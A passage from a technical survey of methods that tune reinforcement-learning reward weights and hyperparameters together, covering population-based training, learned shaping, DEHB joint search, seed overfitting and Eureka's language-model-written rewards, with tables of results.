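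where $N$ is the number of successes in a row, ε is the agent's current tolerance, $\varepsilon_0$ is 7.5 cm and $\varepsilon^*$ is 1 cm. An agent with ten successes at 4 cm scores 0.64, and one with two successes at 1 cm scores 3.

Every 20 million simulated steps, the procedure ranked the agents. The top 30% continued unchanged. The middle 40% kept their networks but mutated their settings, and the bottom 30% copied an agent from the top group and mutated its settings. In a mutation, each setting had a 20% chance of being multiplied or divided by a random number between 1.1 and 1.5, with slightly different rules for settings such as the discount factor. The values below belong to the best agent from one run with two arms:

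| Setting | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for approaching the block, $\alpha_{\text{reach}}$ | 50 | 74.8 |
| Reward for lifting, $\alpha_{\text{pick}}$ | 20 | 22.1 |
| Bonus once the block is up | 300 | 414.4 |
| Reward for approaching the target, $\alpha_{\text{targ}}$ | 200 | 263.5 |
| Bonus for reaching the target | 1,000 | 1,322.7 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.9888 |
| PPO clipping range | 0.1 | 0.2564 |
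| Threshold for adapting the learning rate | 0.016 | 0.0143 |
| Limit on gradient size | 1.0 | 1.028 |
| Weight on value-estimate errors | 4.0 | 5.188 |
| Passes over each batch of experience | 2 | 1 |

All five reward coefficients rose by roughly similar proportions. Relative to the bonus for reaching the target, the reward for approaching the block rose by 13%, the reward for lifting fell by 16%, and the other two changed by less than 5%. The researchers normalised advantages and returns so that the overall reward scale would not affect PPO. The larger changes in this run were therefore in the hyperparameters, especially the clipping range and the number of passes.

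The joint-speed penalty was not among the mutated coefficients, so its relative weight fell as the others grew. The outer loop also did nothing to discourage rough movement, because the selection score ignored it. Petrenko and colleagues warn that their policies push the robot to the limits of its capabilities and could damage real equipment. The weaker penalty may have caused this, but we can't tell from one set of final values.

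In the main comparison, the researchers trained a population of eight agents and eight separate PPO agents with the same total computation, then compared the best agent from each group. The population did better on every task, and on three of them only the population reached a useful level of performance. None of the separate agents reached the 1 cm tolerance in reorientation with a single arm. The population's best agent reached almost 40 targets in a row with two arms. Larger populations did even better on the one-arm version, where the best result was over 42 targets in a row with longer training.

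The separate agents all used the starting settings, so the comparison can't show whether the gain came from better rewards, better hyperparameters or copying the best networks. Copying alone could help a lot in a task where many early habits lead to dead ends, because it moves agents out of them.

### Quick gains and lucky agents

An agent's settings survive only if the agent does well at each comparison. In the round with four agents, suppose C's small pick-up weight would make it the best player after 100,000 matches. If C is in last place after 1,000, it still loses both its network and its settings. Jaderberg and colleagues list this greediness among the method's limitations, along with the difficulty of keeping a population diverse.

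Changing the discount factor, γ, can take a long time to improve an agent. The change immediately makes the agent's value estimates wrong, and performance can drop until the agent has relearned them. Petrenko and colleagues therefore left each agent alone for 50 million steps after a mutation. Even so, only their largest population, with 32 agents, found solutions with a higher γ. Its best agent sometimes put the block back on the table, turned it and picked it up again, which is slower but reduces the risk of dropping it. Perhaps the smaller populations eliminated agents with a higher γ too early, or didn't try enough mutations.

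Luck is a bigger problem in small populations. In the four-agent example, a single copy leaves half the population descended from A, and A's settings would spread even if it had only been lucky in its matches. A win rate measured over 100 matches has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the luckiest of 30 equally good agents would appear to win about 60% of the time. Petrenko and colleagues waited 200 million steps before the first comparison to stop copies of one lucky agent from filling the population.

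The result is also hard to reproduce. The final values for the two-arm robot are only the last in a schedule that changed during training, and a new agent trained with them from the start would learn differently. Someone could record and replay the whole schedule, but each change suited the agent's network at that moment. Another seed might need the same change earlier or not at all. A search over fixed configurations gives other researchers something simpler to repeat and test.

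Later variants mainly improve the choice of new settings. Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts (2020) proposed PB2, which replaces random mutations with a Gaussian-process model. The model predicts how much an agent will improve with given settings over the next stretch of training, and it gives older results less weight because the best settings change over time. This makes better use of a small population, but PB2 is still greedy because it chooses settings based on the next gain.

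Wan and colleagues went further with Bayesian generational population-based training. According to Petrenko and colleagues, this method uses Bayesian optimisation within a limited region of settings and tunes the neural network's structure along with the hyperparameters. It did very well on standard simulated robots such as Half-Cheetah and Humanoid.

In a newer variant, *LLM-guided population-based reinforcement learning*, a language model manages the population and its settings. After 150 episodes of balancing a pole on a cart, the best agent scored 192.7, compared with 119.8 for standard population-based training. The maximum in this version of the task is 500, so neither method came close to solving it, and the result is weak evidence about long training runs.

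### Learning how far to trust a shaping term

A population needs many agents, but some methods adapt the reward weights while training just one. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start with a task reward $r$ and a shaping term $f$ that someone has already written. A second learned function, $z_\phi$, decides how much the shaping counts for each state and action:

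$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z_\phi(s,a)\, f(s,a)$$

The policy learns from the combined reward $\tilde r$, while the method adjusts the parameters φ of the weight function to maximise the task reward $r$ alone. These are two nested problems, as in a search over configurations, but the method alternates between them during a single run.

To improve φ, the method needs to know how a change in the shaping weight would affect the policy. One of the three versions that Hu and colleagues propose looks back at a single policy update. If θ are the policy's parameters and η is the learning rate, the update was

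$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \sum_i g_i\, \tilde Q_i, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $\tilde Q_i$ is the return after action $i$ with shaping included, and $g_i$ is the direction that makes this action more likely. In the simplest case, $z$ is one number for all states. The effect of $z$ on the task return $J$ is then

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} \approx \eta\; \nabla_\theta J \cdot \sum_i g_i F_i$$

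where $F_i$ is the discounted sum of shaping terms after action $i$. The dot product compares the direction in which the task reward would move the policy with the direction in which the shaping moves it. Suppose the policy has two parameters and the task reward favours the direction (2, −1). If the shaping pushes towards (1, 1), the product is 1 and its weight rises. If the shaping pushes towards (−1, 1), the product is −3 and its weight falls. The weight can fall below zero, which turns a misleading bonus into a penalty.

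Hu and colleagues first tested the method on a pole-balancing task with a shaping term that was clearly helpful. The agent lost 1 point if the pole fell and gained 0.1 for each push in the right direction. With discrete actions, PPO without shaping kept the pole up for about 170 of a possible 200 steps, and the methods with shaping came close to 200. With continuous actions, two versions of the method raised the average shaping weight from 1.0 to 1.5 and 1.8. Learning the weights added little on this task, because adding the shaping term at full strength also worked.

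They matter more when the designer has made a mistake. In a later test with harmful shaping, Hu and colleagues report that the method still learned good policies, either by ignoring the shaping term or by making it useful. Population-based training could also reduce a harmful weight, but in Capture the Flag and DexPBT it multiplied weights by positive factors, so it could never reverse their sign.

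The method depends on the task reward providing some information. If a lander receives points only for landing and has never landed, the task reward gives no basis for comparing shaping rewards. The method also assumes that the task reward is correct. If that reward is a poor proxy for the intended goal, the method will favor whatever shaping raises the proxy.

### A walking robot that adjusts its own penalties

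Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, adapt the weights for safety during training. Their method, ROGER, is for robots that have to learn to walk without falling over. The reward combines forward speed $R_0$ with penalties $R_i$, here for sideways and forward tilt:

$$R = \lambda_0 R_0 - \sum_i \lambda_i R_i$$

The designer gives each penalty a limit $\tau_i$, and the weights follow from how close the robot is to these limits:

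$$\Delta = \min\Big\{\sum_j (\tilde R_j/\tau_j)^2,\; 1\Big\}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \Delta, \qquad \lambda_i = \Delta\,\frac{(\tilde R_i/\tau_i)^2}{\sum_j (\tilde R_j/\tau_j)^2}$$

$\tilde R_i$ is an estimate of the penalty with a safety margin for the randomness of exploration. With both limits at 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, the weights change like this:

| Sideways tilt | Forward tilt | Weight on speed | Weight on sideways tilt | Weight on forward tilt |
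|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

While a robot walks upright, it learns almost entirely from its speed. Near the tilt limit, speed stops counting and it learns only to tilt less. The designer still has to choose the limits, but a maximum tilt in radians is easier to choose than an abstract reward weight.

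In simulation, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong trained a 60-kg four-legged robot for 500 episodes, with at least ten repetitions for each method. ROGER kept violations of the limits close to zero throughout training, and its robots earned up to 50% more speed reward than those trained with comparable methods. The researchers chose the other methods' settings by grid search, which makes the comparison fairer. A fixed penalty from that search also kept the robot safe, with three violations in 25,000 steps, so safety didn't require changing the weights during training.

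On standard simulated robots, ROGER performed as well as the default reward or up to 100% better, with 60% less torque and tilt. A real four-legged robot then learned to walk from scratch in under an hour without falling. Its controller was built to produce rhythmic leg movements and explored more smoothly than PPO, which probably also helped prevent falls.

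## Four simulated control tasks: one search over rewards and hyperparameters

Google's AutoRL tuned either the reward or the hyperparameters of its simulated walkers, but never both at once. Dierkes and colleagues ran the missing comparison. On four simulated tasks they used the same search method in three ways: on the hyperparameters alone, on the reward alone, and on both together. The two one-sided searches look for

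$$\theta^* \in \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathcal{O}_{\text{goal}}\big(A_\theta(\mathcal{M}_{\hat\alpha,\hat w})\big), \qquad (\alpha^*, w^*) \in \arg\max_{\alpha,\, w}\; \mathcal{O}_{\text{goal}}\big(A_{\hat\theta}(\mathcal{M}_{\alpha,w})\big)$$

A hat marks a fixed value. The fixed reward weights were each benchmark's defaults, and the fixed hyperparameters were published baselines, which the researchers improved slightly where they could. The joint search is the one given earlier for the lander.

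All three searches judged agents by a task metric that doesn't depend on the reward weights:

| Task | Task metric | Reward settings in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, with continuous throttles | Time to land (less is better) | Distance, velocity, tilt, leg contact |
| Ant, a four-legged walker | Distance walked | Distance, staying healthy, force on the joints |
| Humanoid, a two-legged walker | Distance walked | Distance, staying healthy, force on the joints |
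| Wipe, a robot arm with a sponge | Dirt wiped off a table (at most 142) | Dirt wiped, distance to the dirt (two settings), contact, force, acceleration, collisions |

The searches could change seven hyperparameters for PPO and four for SAC, including the learning rate and the discount factor for both. Simulating Wipe took so much computation that the researchers used only SAC on it, which left seven pairs of task and algorithm.

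Each reward weight could range from zero to the next power of ten above its default, so a default of 100 gave a range from 0 to 1,000. Dierkes and colleagues reasoned that practitioners usually know roughly how important a term is but not its exact ratio to the others.

### How the lander's settings depend on one another

Before searching, the researchers mapped how pairs of settings interact when PPO learns to land. They paired each of three hyperparameters (the discount factor γ, the advantage estimation λ and the learning rate) with each of three reward weights (distance, velocity and tilt). For each pair, they tried every combination of 100 values per setting, averaged the landing time over ten seeds, and kept everything else at its baseline. A full map of one pair takes 100,000 training runs.

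The best distance weight changed a lot with the hyperparameters, and the best velocity weight changed less. The best tilt weight hardly changed and stayed near zero almost everywhere, which suggests that the lander doesn't need the tilt penalty to learn. The best γ and λ depended strongly on the distance weight, but the best learning rate was nearly the same for every reward.

Even if the best reward weight changes with the hyperparameter, that alone doesn't justify tuning the two together. If landing times are almost equal over a wide range of weights, which weight comes out best is down to chance, and a designer loses little by picking another. The sharp edges on the maps are stronger evidence. In places, a small change of weight took PPO from landing to failing, and the weight at which this happened depended on the hyperparameter. Some ranges of weights gave poor results whatever the hyperparameter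 was.

The researchers also marked on these maps the configurations that their joint searches later chose. Many lay outside the regions that looked good. The joint searches had also changed the other settings, so maps that held those settings at baseline no longer applied. A designer who used such maps to tune the lander two settings at a time could therefore miss good configurations.

### How DEHB searches

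The search used DEHB (Awad, Mallik and Hutter, 2021), which combines two older methods. *Differential evolution* generates new configurations, and *Hyperband* sets how long to train each one.

Differential evolution keeps a population of configurations. To make a new one, it picks three others at random and adds part of the difference between two of them to the third:

$$v = x_1 + F\,(x_2 - x_3), \qquad F = 0.5$$

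Suppose the search covers only the lander's distance weight and λ, and the three configurations are (100, 0.95), (300, 0.98) and (100, 0.90). Half the difference between the last two is (100, 0.04), and adding this to the first gives the mutant, (200, 0.99). The method then creates a child by taking each value from either the mutant or an existing member of the population, with equal chance, and at least one value from the mutant. If the existing member is (50, 0.92), the child might be (200, 0.92). The child replaces that member if it scores at least as well. The steps are large early on, when the population is spread out, and shrink as its members become more alike.

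Hyperband saves computation by stopping weak configurations early. In its basic unit, a *bracket*, nine configurations train for one ninth of the usual steps, the best three train for a third, and the best of those trains for the full length. Each stage uses as many steps as one full run, so the bracket takes the equivalent of three full runs, instead of the nine needed to train every configuration to the end.

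The saving has a price, because the short runs can eliminate a configuration that starts slowly and would have finished first. Hyperband hedges against this with other brackets that start later and try fewer configurations. With three training lengths, as in the four-task study, one round looks like this:

| Bracket | Runs at 1/9 length | Runs at 1/3 length | Full runs | Cost in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
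| A | 9 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | – | 5 | 1 | 2.7 |
| C | – | – | 3 | 3 |

Plain Hyperband draws all its configurations at random, without using results from earlier brackets, while DEHB draws at random only at the start. In the first round, DEHB promotes the best configurations from the short runs to longer ones. In later rounds, it uses the best configurations from the short runs as parents, from which differential evolution builds candidates for the next run length. A candidate enters the population at that length only if it beats the member it would replace, so a poor configuration from the short runs does little damage.

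Awad and colleagues found DEHB about twice as fast as random search on the only reinforcement learning problem they tested, which was tuning seven hyperparameters of PPO on a pole-balancing task. Their headline speedup of up to 1,000 times comes from tuning an ordinary neural network on a fixed dataset, where the scores are much less noisy.

Short runs are useful only if early scores predict late ones. For hyperparameters they often do, because agents with good settings tend to learn quickly and those with bad settings fall behind soon after training starts. Early scores could be less reliable for reward weights. A large bonus for intermediate progress may speed up the first ninth of training but distract the agent later, as a bonus for picking up flags can distract a skilled Capture the Flag player. Dierkes's maps of the lander used complete runs, so they don't show how often this happens.

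### What the three searches found

Dierkes and colleagues repeated every search five times. During a search, each configuration's score was an average over three seeds. Afterwards they retrained each search's winner with ten new seeds. The table gives the median of those ten runs, and then the median over the five searches:

| Task and algorithm | Baseline | Reward only | Hyperparameters only | Both | Both, with random reward weights |
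|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, PPO (less is better) | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 | 262 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC (less is better) | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 | 171 |
| Ant, PPO | 6785 | 6706 | 8111 | 8049 | 8013 |
| Ant, SAC | – | 7927 | 8282 | 8199 | 8064 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4196 | 4464 | 4826 | 5433 | 5112 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3273 | 5284 | 4881 | 6033 | 5913 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 | 134 |

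Joint search clearly beat both tuning only the rewards and tuning only the hyperparameters in four of the seven cases: PPO on the lander, both algorithms on Humanoid, and Wipe. Its lead over the better of the two was 14% for SAC on Humanoid and only 3% on Wipe. For SAC on the lander and on Ant, it tied for best. For PPO on Ant, tuning only the hyperparameters beat joint search by 0.8%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017).

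Some of the reported p-values are below 10⁻⁴⁰, although each condition has only five independent searches. The significance test relies on an approximation that tends to overstate certainty when there are so few. The 14% lead on Humanoid doesn't depend on this approximation, but the leads of one or two percent might.

Neither the reward nor the hyperparameters mattered more in general. SAC on Humanoid gained more from a new reward, while SAC on Wipe gained far more from new hyperparameters. Someone facing a new task wouldn't know beforehand which to tune, and Dierkes and colleagues give this as one reason to tune both.

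The results also show whether the gains from the two kinds of tuning add up. These are the improvements over the baseline on two of the tasks:

| Task and algorithm | Reward only | Hyperparameters only | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, PPO (time saved) | −14 | 8 | −6 | 39 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC (time saved) | 33 | 14 | 47 | 31 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 268 | 630 | 898 | 1237 |
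| Humanoid, SAC | 2011 | 1608 | 3619 | 2760 |

With PPO, the joint gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains. On the lander, tuning only the reward or only the hyperparameters achieved little, and the improvement appeared only when both were tuned. With SAC, the joint gain was smaller than the sum, perhaps because a better reward and better hyperparameters partly fixed the same problem, or because the agents were getting close to the best the task allows. Tuning both improved results more than tuning one in three of these four rows, but the PPO results are better evidence that the reward and hyperparameters depend on each other.

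**Random weights.** In the last column of the results, DEHB chose the hyperparameters while each trial received random reward weights. With SAC, this method scored 5913 on Humanoid, not significantly different from 6033, and 134 on Wipe. It also had the best SAC score on the lander. The outer loop still kept the best combination it tried, so the final weights weren't arbitrary. But the result suggests that many sets of weights work well for SAC, and that letting the weights vary mattered more than guiding the search. PPO benefited more from a guided search, which scored 234 on the lander, where lower is better, against 262 with random weights, and 5433 on Humanoid against 5112.

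Humanoid's default reward gives the robot 5 points a step for staying healthy and weights forward distance at 1.25, a ratio of 4. In the best configurations, the ratio was about 0.3 with PPO and 0.4 with SAC. Under the default reward, the robot earns a lot by staying on its feet, so it has less incentive to risk a fall by walking faster. Google's earlier searches on its own version of Humanoid also ended with a very low weight on staying alive.

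Two of the best single configurations weaken the case for joint tuning. For PPO on the lander, the best configuration from any of the searches landed in a time of 207 and had all seven hyperparameters at their baseline values, so it came from a search over the reward alone. For PPO on Ant, the best configuration had the default reward. A search over only the reward or only the hyperparameters has fewer settings to cover with the same number of trials, and it can do very well if the part held fixed is already good.

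SAC on Ant and Humanoid had one more setting, the reward scale α. Raising α has the same effect as raising all the reward weights in proportion, so the researchers rescaled each proposed set of weights to the default total (6.35 for Humanoid) and let α alone determine the size of the reward. On Ant, this gave 8199, compared with 7625 for a search that varied the scale through wider weight ranges instead. On Humanoid, the difference was too small to be significant.

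### Cost and consistency

Every search had the same budget whether it tuned one component or both: the equivalent of 133 full training runs with PPO and 80 with SAC. The quickest searches, with PPO on the lander, took about 4 hours on 25 processor cores. SAC on Humanoid took 60 hours on six graphics processors, and Wipe took 120 hours on 32 cores. In nearly every SAC experiment, the joint search reached the best one-sided result after about a third of its budget and kept improving. (It needed two thirds in the version of Wipe with a penalty for inconsistency.)

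Adding the reward weights to a hyperparameter search therefore took little extra compute here. The full search still takes much more compute than training one agent, and a designer who has a good published configuration may not need it.

The penalty for inconsistency was a second way of scoring agents. It subtracts the standard deviation of the task score across episodes from its average:

$$\mathcal{O}^{\text{mo}}_{\text{goal}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[o_{\text{goal}}] - \sigma[o_{\text{goal}}]$$

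A walker that averages 6,000 with a standard deviation of 720 scores 5,280. Another that averages 5,900 with a standard deviation of 60 scores 5,840, so it ranks higher even though it covers slightly less ground on average.

With this penalty, the variation of jointly tuned SAC on Humanoid fell from 12% of its average to 1%, and the average rose from 6033 to 6103. PPO's variation on Humanoid fell from 7% to 1%, and its average also rose slightly. On Ant, the variation fell from 12% to 6% with PPO and from 23% to 18% with SAC, and both lost less than 2% in distance. On Wipe, however, the average dropped from 136 to 130 and the variation rose from 8% to 10%. The hyperparameter search scored 131, so the joint search had no advantage on this task with the penalty.

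The penalty concerns how a trained policy varies from one episode to the next, which is separate from whether training again with the same configuration will produce an equally good policy.

### The cleaner table with the lower return

Dierkes and colleagues also scored all the trained agents on each benchmark's default reward, which the joint search had been free to change. On this reward, the jointly tuned agents did at least as well as any others on Humanoid and, in most cases, on the lander. SAC landers earned 287 points, compared with 276 for the baseline and well above the 200 that counts as a solution. This is reassuring because a search for short landing times could have produced landers that came down fast and crashed.

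Wipe gave the opposite result:

| SAC agent on Wipe | Dirt wiped | Return on the default reward |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 101 | 108 |
| Reward tuned | 108 | 77 |
| Hyperparameters tuned | 132 | 134 |
| Both tuned | 136 | 127 |

The jointly tuned robots cleaned the most but earned less of the default reward than those with only their hyperparameters tuned. The default reward was at fault, because a robot can collect more of it by leaving some dirt and keeping its sponge in contact with the table until the episode ends than by finishing the job quickly. This is a milder form of the problem with the circling bicycle.

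Some drop in return is normal when an agent has trained on a different reward. But ranking the two methods by default return would have been misleading. The row for reward tuning is an even stronger example, where the robots wiped 7% more dirt than the baseline but had a 29% lower default return.

A change in the discount factor may have helped the jointly tuned robots to finish. A payment of 1 at every step is worth up to 100 at γ = 0.99, the baseline value, and about 6 at γ = 0.83, the value in the best published configuration. Under the lower value, a robot gives up much less by wiping away the last of the dirt and ending those payments. (The published search range for γ doesn't appear to include 0.83, so the figure needs some care.)

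The task metric is also incomplete, because it counts dirt and ignores how hard the arm presses. In the best configuration, the penalty for excessive force fell from 0.05 to 0.03 while the reward for wiping rose from 50 to 82, so the penalty shrank to about a third of its original size relative to the reward. The penalties for acceleration and for hitting the arm's limits went up, which would make movement smoother, although the metric did not require it. A factory that needed to protect its tables would have to add force to the metric or check it separately.

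### Why the winner looks better than it is

Any search that keeps the highest score also tends to keep the luckiest. Suppose 100 configurations are equally good and each score has some bell-shaped noise. The highest of the 100 will then be about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, on average. If a configuration's true average is μ, its runs have a standard deviation of σ, and the search uses $k$ seeds for each, the winning score is about

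$$\mu + 2.5\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}$$

If walkers have a true average of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 600 between seeds, the winner appears to average about 5,870 with three seeds per configuration and 5,470 with ten. The multiplier is about 1.5 for ten configurations and 3.2 for a thousand, so the exaggeration grows slowly as the search gets longer.

The remedy is to retrain the winning configuration with seeds that the search never used. Luck in the search doesn't carry over to the new runs, so their average is a fair estimate. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes estimating the maximum of a noisy function as the main difficulty in finding the best performance a system can reach. Cross-validation is a general tool for choosing hyperparameters in supervised learning, but it isn't obvious how to use it in reinforcement learning.

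Retraining and retesting the winning configuration corrects its reported score, but it can't recover a better configuration that the search may have rejected because of an unlucky run.

The ten new seeds in the four-task study protect its table of results from this bias, but only partly protect its list of best configurations. The configuration listed for SAC on Humanoid scored 6583 in its ten retests, but the researchers picked it from dozens of candidates based on those same retests, so it will probably score somewhat lower if trained again.

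Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured how large the gap can be. They tuned up to 11 hyperparameters of PPO on Acrobot, where a two-part pendulum has to swing its tip above a line and each step costs a point. Each search had a budget of ten full runs. The numbers are points lost, so lower is better:

| Seeds used in tuning | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
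|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

With up to five tuning seeds, DEHB did better than random search on those seeds, but random search did better on new seeds in every row. A stronger search method can be better at finding configurations that happen to suit the tuning seeds.

Using more tuning seeds should reduce the role of luck. Random search did much better with three seeds than with one, but DEHB did worse. Eimer and colleagues suggest that scoring each configuration on several seeds makes the search problem much harder, and only ten full runs gave little opportunity to solve it. The results also varied greatly between repetitions of the same search. On a second task, in which SAC had to swing up a pendulum, DEHB with three tuning seeds scored 125 in the search and 145 on new seeds, a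 far smaller gap.

In a larger test, they used budgets of 16 and 64 runs on three simulated robots from Brax and three video games from Procgen. They tuned on five seeds and ranked the methods on ten new ones, with 1 as the best rank:

| Method | Brax, 16 runs | Brax, 64 runs | Procgen, 16 runs | Procgen, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Published hand-tuned settings | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
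| Random search | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

Finding the hand-tuned settings for Procgen took 810 runs. On Brax, random search overfitted to the tuning seeds when it had more runs. PB2, a population method that uses a statistical model to predict good settings, once did about five times worse on new seeds than on its tuning seeds. BGT, a larger population method that also tunes the network's structure, mostly failed on Brax, though its designers intended it for much bigger budgets.

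Dierkes and colleagues chose DEHB because of these results. The results cover only hyperparameters, with the benchmarks' own rewards, and six tasks are too few to rank search methods in general. *HPO-RL-Bench* (Shala, Pineda Arango and colleagues, 2024) allows search methods to be compared with less computation. It provides training results computed in advance for six algorithms on 22 tasks, so a search method can look up a score instead of training an agent. These results also cover only hyperparameters, so they can't be used to determine which method is best for tuning rewards and hyperparameters together.

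Eimer and colleagues recommend choosing separate tuning and test seeds before the search starts, giving every method in a comparison the same tuning budget, and reporting the ranges searched. They also advise tuning as many hyperparameters as possible. In their experiments, one or two hyperparameters usually had most of the influence on a task, but which ones differed between tasks.

### Should every project tune both?

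Dierkes and colleagues conclude that joint tuning should be best practice, and their strongest argument concerns new tasks. In their study, the searches that tuned only rewards or only hyperparameters had an advantage, because the values they held fixed came from years of work on well-known benchmarks. Joint search did about as well or better without starting from good values for either. On a task that nobody has studied, a designer would have to guess the fixed values.

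The search based its ranges for the reward weights on the defaults and limited batch sizes to half, equal to or double the baseline. Someone with a new task would have to choose these ranges without such reference points. A range that is too narrow can exclude the best weights, and one that is too wide uses up trials on rewards the agent can't learn from.

The study also lacks the most natural comparison, a search that tunes the reward for half the trials and the hyperparameters for the other half. Google used a sequence of this kind for its office robots. The comparison with searches that tune only one component shows that tuning both often helps. Showing that they need to be tuned at the same time would require running the two-stage search with the same total number of trials. The PPO results on the lander suggest that the two-stage search might do badly there, since tuning the reward alone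 made the landings slower.

The evidence so far supports joint search as a sensible default for a new task if the designer can run about a hundred training runs and has a task metric worth optimising. For a familiar benchmark with a good reward, tuning only the hyperparameters may work equally well, as it did on Ant.

Later work has extended joint search but has not repeated this comparison. Acharya Adde and Gottschalk (2026), in *Hyperparameter and Neural Architecture Search via Evolutionary Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, searched over the structure of a driving agent's neural network together with four PPO hyperparameters. The joint search produced agents with higher rewards and smaller networks than a search over the structure alone. They kept the reward formula fixed and ranked agents partly by the training reward.

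In *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) changed both the reward and the hyperparameters by hand. Their agent learns to adjust four settings of an optimisation algorithm while it runs. Standard training worked poorly, so they shifted the reward by a constant, made the agent look further ahead, and split up its choice of actions. With these changes DDQN learned good policies, but PPO often collapsed even after extensive tests of the reward shift.

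The closest successor is *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026), which uses a single outer search to tune 14 settings for an agent that learns to park a car. Three belong to the algorithm (the learning rate and two that control how long and how much the agent explores). The other 11 belong to the reward and the rules for ending an episode, including the penalties for distance, bad alignment and switching between forward and reverse.

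Two of these ranges make the choice of task metric important. The collision penalty ranges from 0 to 50, so the search may train a car with no penalty for hitting an obstacle. The search can also vary the score at which a parking attempt counts as successful, from 94 to 99.9. If the outer loop used this threshold to count successes, it could raise the success rate by accepting worse parking. Using a fixed threshold and counting collisions separately would avoid both problems.

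## Eureka and its successors: language models that write the reward

The parking search could adjust 14 settings, but a person had decided what each one meant. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had a language model write the entire reward formula as code, so its search could add, remove and rewrite terms as well as reweight them.

### One round of the loop

Eureka gives the language model a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. The code shows which quantities a reward may use, such as the positions of a robot's fingertips. The model writes a batch of candidate rewards (16 in the original experiments), and the system trains an agent from scratch on each. The system scores the agents by the task metric, keeps the reward that produced the best agent, and prompts the model for a batch of revisions to it. After five rounds, the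 system returns the best reward found.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) follows one such round on a task in which a simulated robot arm has to press a button. The model wrote eight rewards, and all eight passed a check for coding errors. PPO then trained an agent on each for a million steps. The best reward, A, produced an agent that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst, H, produced one that never succeeded. Eureka kept only A, which had terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred on it. The system gave the model a record of how these terms had changed during training, and the model used it to revise A into A′.

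The same model wrote rewards A and H from the same instructions, so the agent can learn nothing useful from a reward that runs without errors. Some of the gap between them may be chance, since each was used in only one training run.

Ma and colleagues call the record of the terms a *reward reflection*. From the task metric alone, the model could learn that H had failed, but not why. If the record for H showed the reaching term climbing to its maximum while the pressing term stayed at zero, the model could infer that the arm had learned to hover over the button. It could then raise the weight on pressing or reward a partial press. When they removed the reflection and gave the model only the task metric, the average normalised score on nine of their tasks fell by 28.6%.

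Eureka includes the code from one revision, for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target angle. The first version contained the term $e^{-20d}$, where $d$ measures how far the object is from that angle. The language model changed the 20 to 30, so at $d = 0.05$ the term fell from 0.37 to 0.22, and the agent had to be more precise to get the same reward. The first version also added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, which gave the agent more reward when the object had rolled away. The revision replaced it with a term that shrinks with distance.

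In the same revision, the model added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. For a spin speed $v$ above 0.5, the code subtracts 0.2 times

$$p = e^{-5(v - 0.5)}$$

The penalty is 1 just above the limit and 0.007 at a speed of 1.5, so it almost disappears when the object spins fast. Nothing in the loop checks whether a term does what its name suggests, so the search keeps the mistake if agents trained on the reward score well.

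### Eureka's results in 2023

Using GPT-4, Ma and colleagues tested the loop on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They reported that its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks. This figure seems to include ties, because elsewhere they describe the rewards as matching or beating the experts on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other, which makes 24 of 29. The average improvement was 52% on a normalised scale:

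$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{sparse}}{|\text{human} - \text{sparse}|}$$

Here "sparse" is the score of an agent trained directly on the task metric. If that agent scores 2, an agent trained on the human reward scores 10, and an agent trained on Eureka's reward scores 14, the normalised score is 1.5. The ratio becomes very large on any task where the human reward barely improves on the sparse score, so a few tasks can dominate the average.

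The search also took a lot of compute. Each task required training 400 agents, across five independent runs of five rounds with 16 candidates per round. Revision helped, since two rounds of 16 candidates gave better rewards than one round of 32. With extra training in stages, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen through many cycles in a row, which Ma and colleagues describe as a first.

All the agents learned by PPO with fixed hyperparameters that other people had tuned for the human rewards. This put Eureka's rewards at a disadvantage in the comparison. However, the search also selected Eureka's rewards under those settings, so the rewards may be overfit to them, as many rewards in Hungry Thirsty were overfit to one discount factor. One reason Ma and colleagues gave for the reflection is that a reward can succeed with one algorithm and fail with another. Their loop adapts the reward to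 the algorithm it is given, but they didn't test whether the results hold up with different hyperparameters.

### Six methods at the same budget

Researchers have published many variations on this loop, usually with different language models, tasks and amounts of training, which makes their results hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, rebuilds 14 methods as settings of a single program called BIRD and compares six of them directly.

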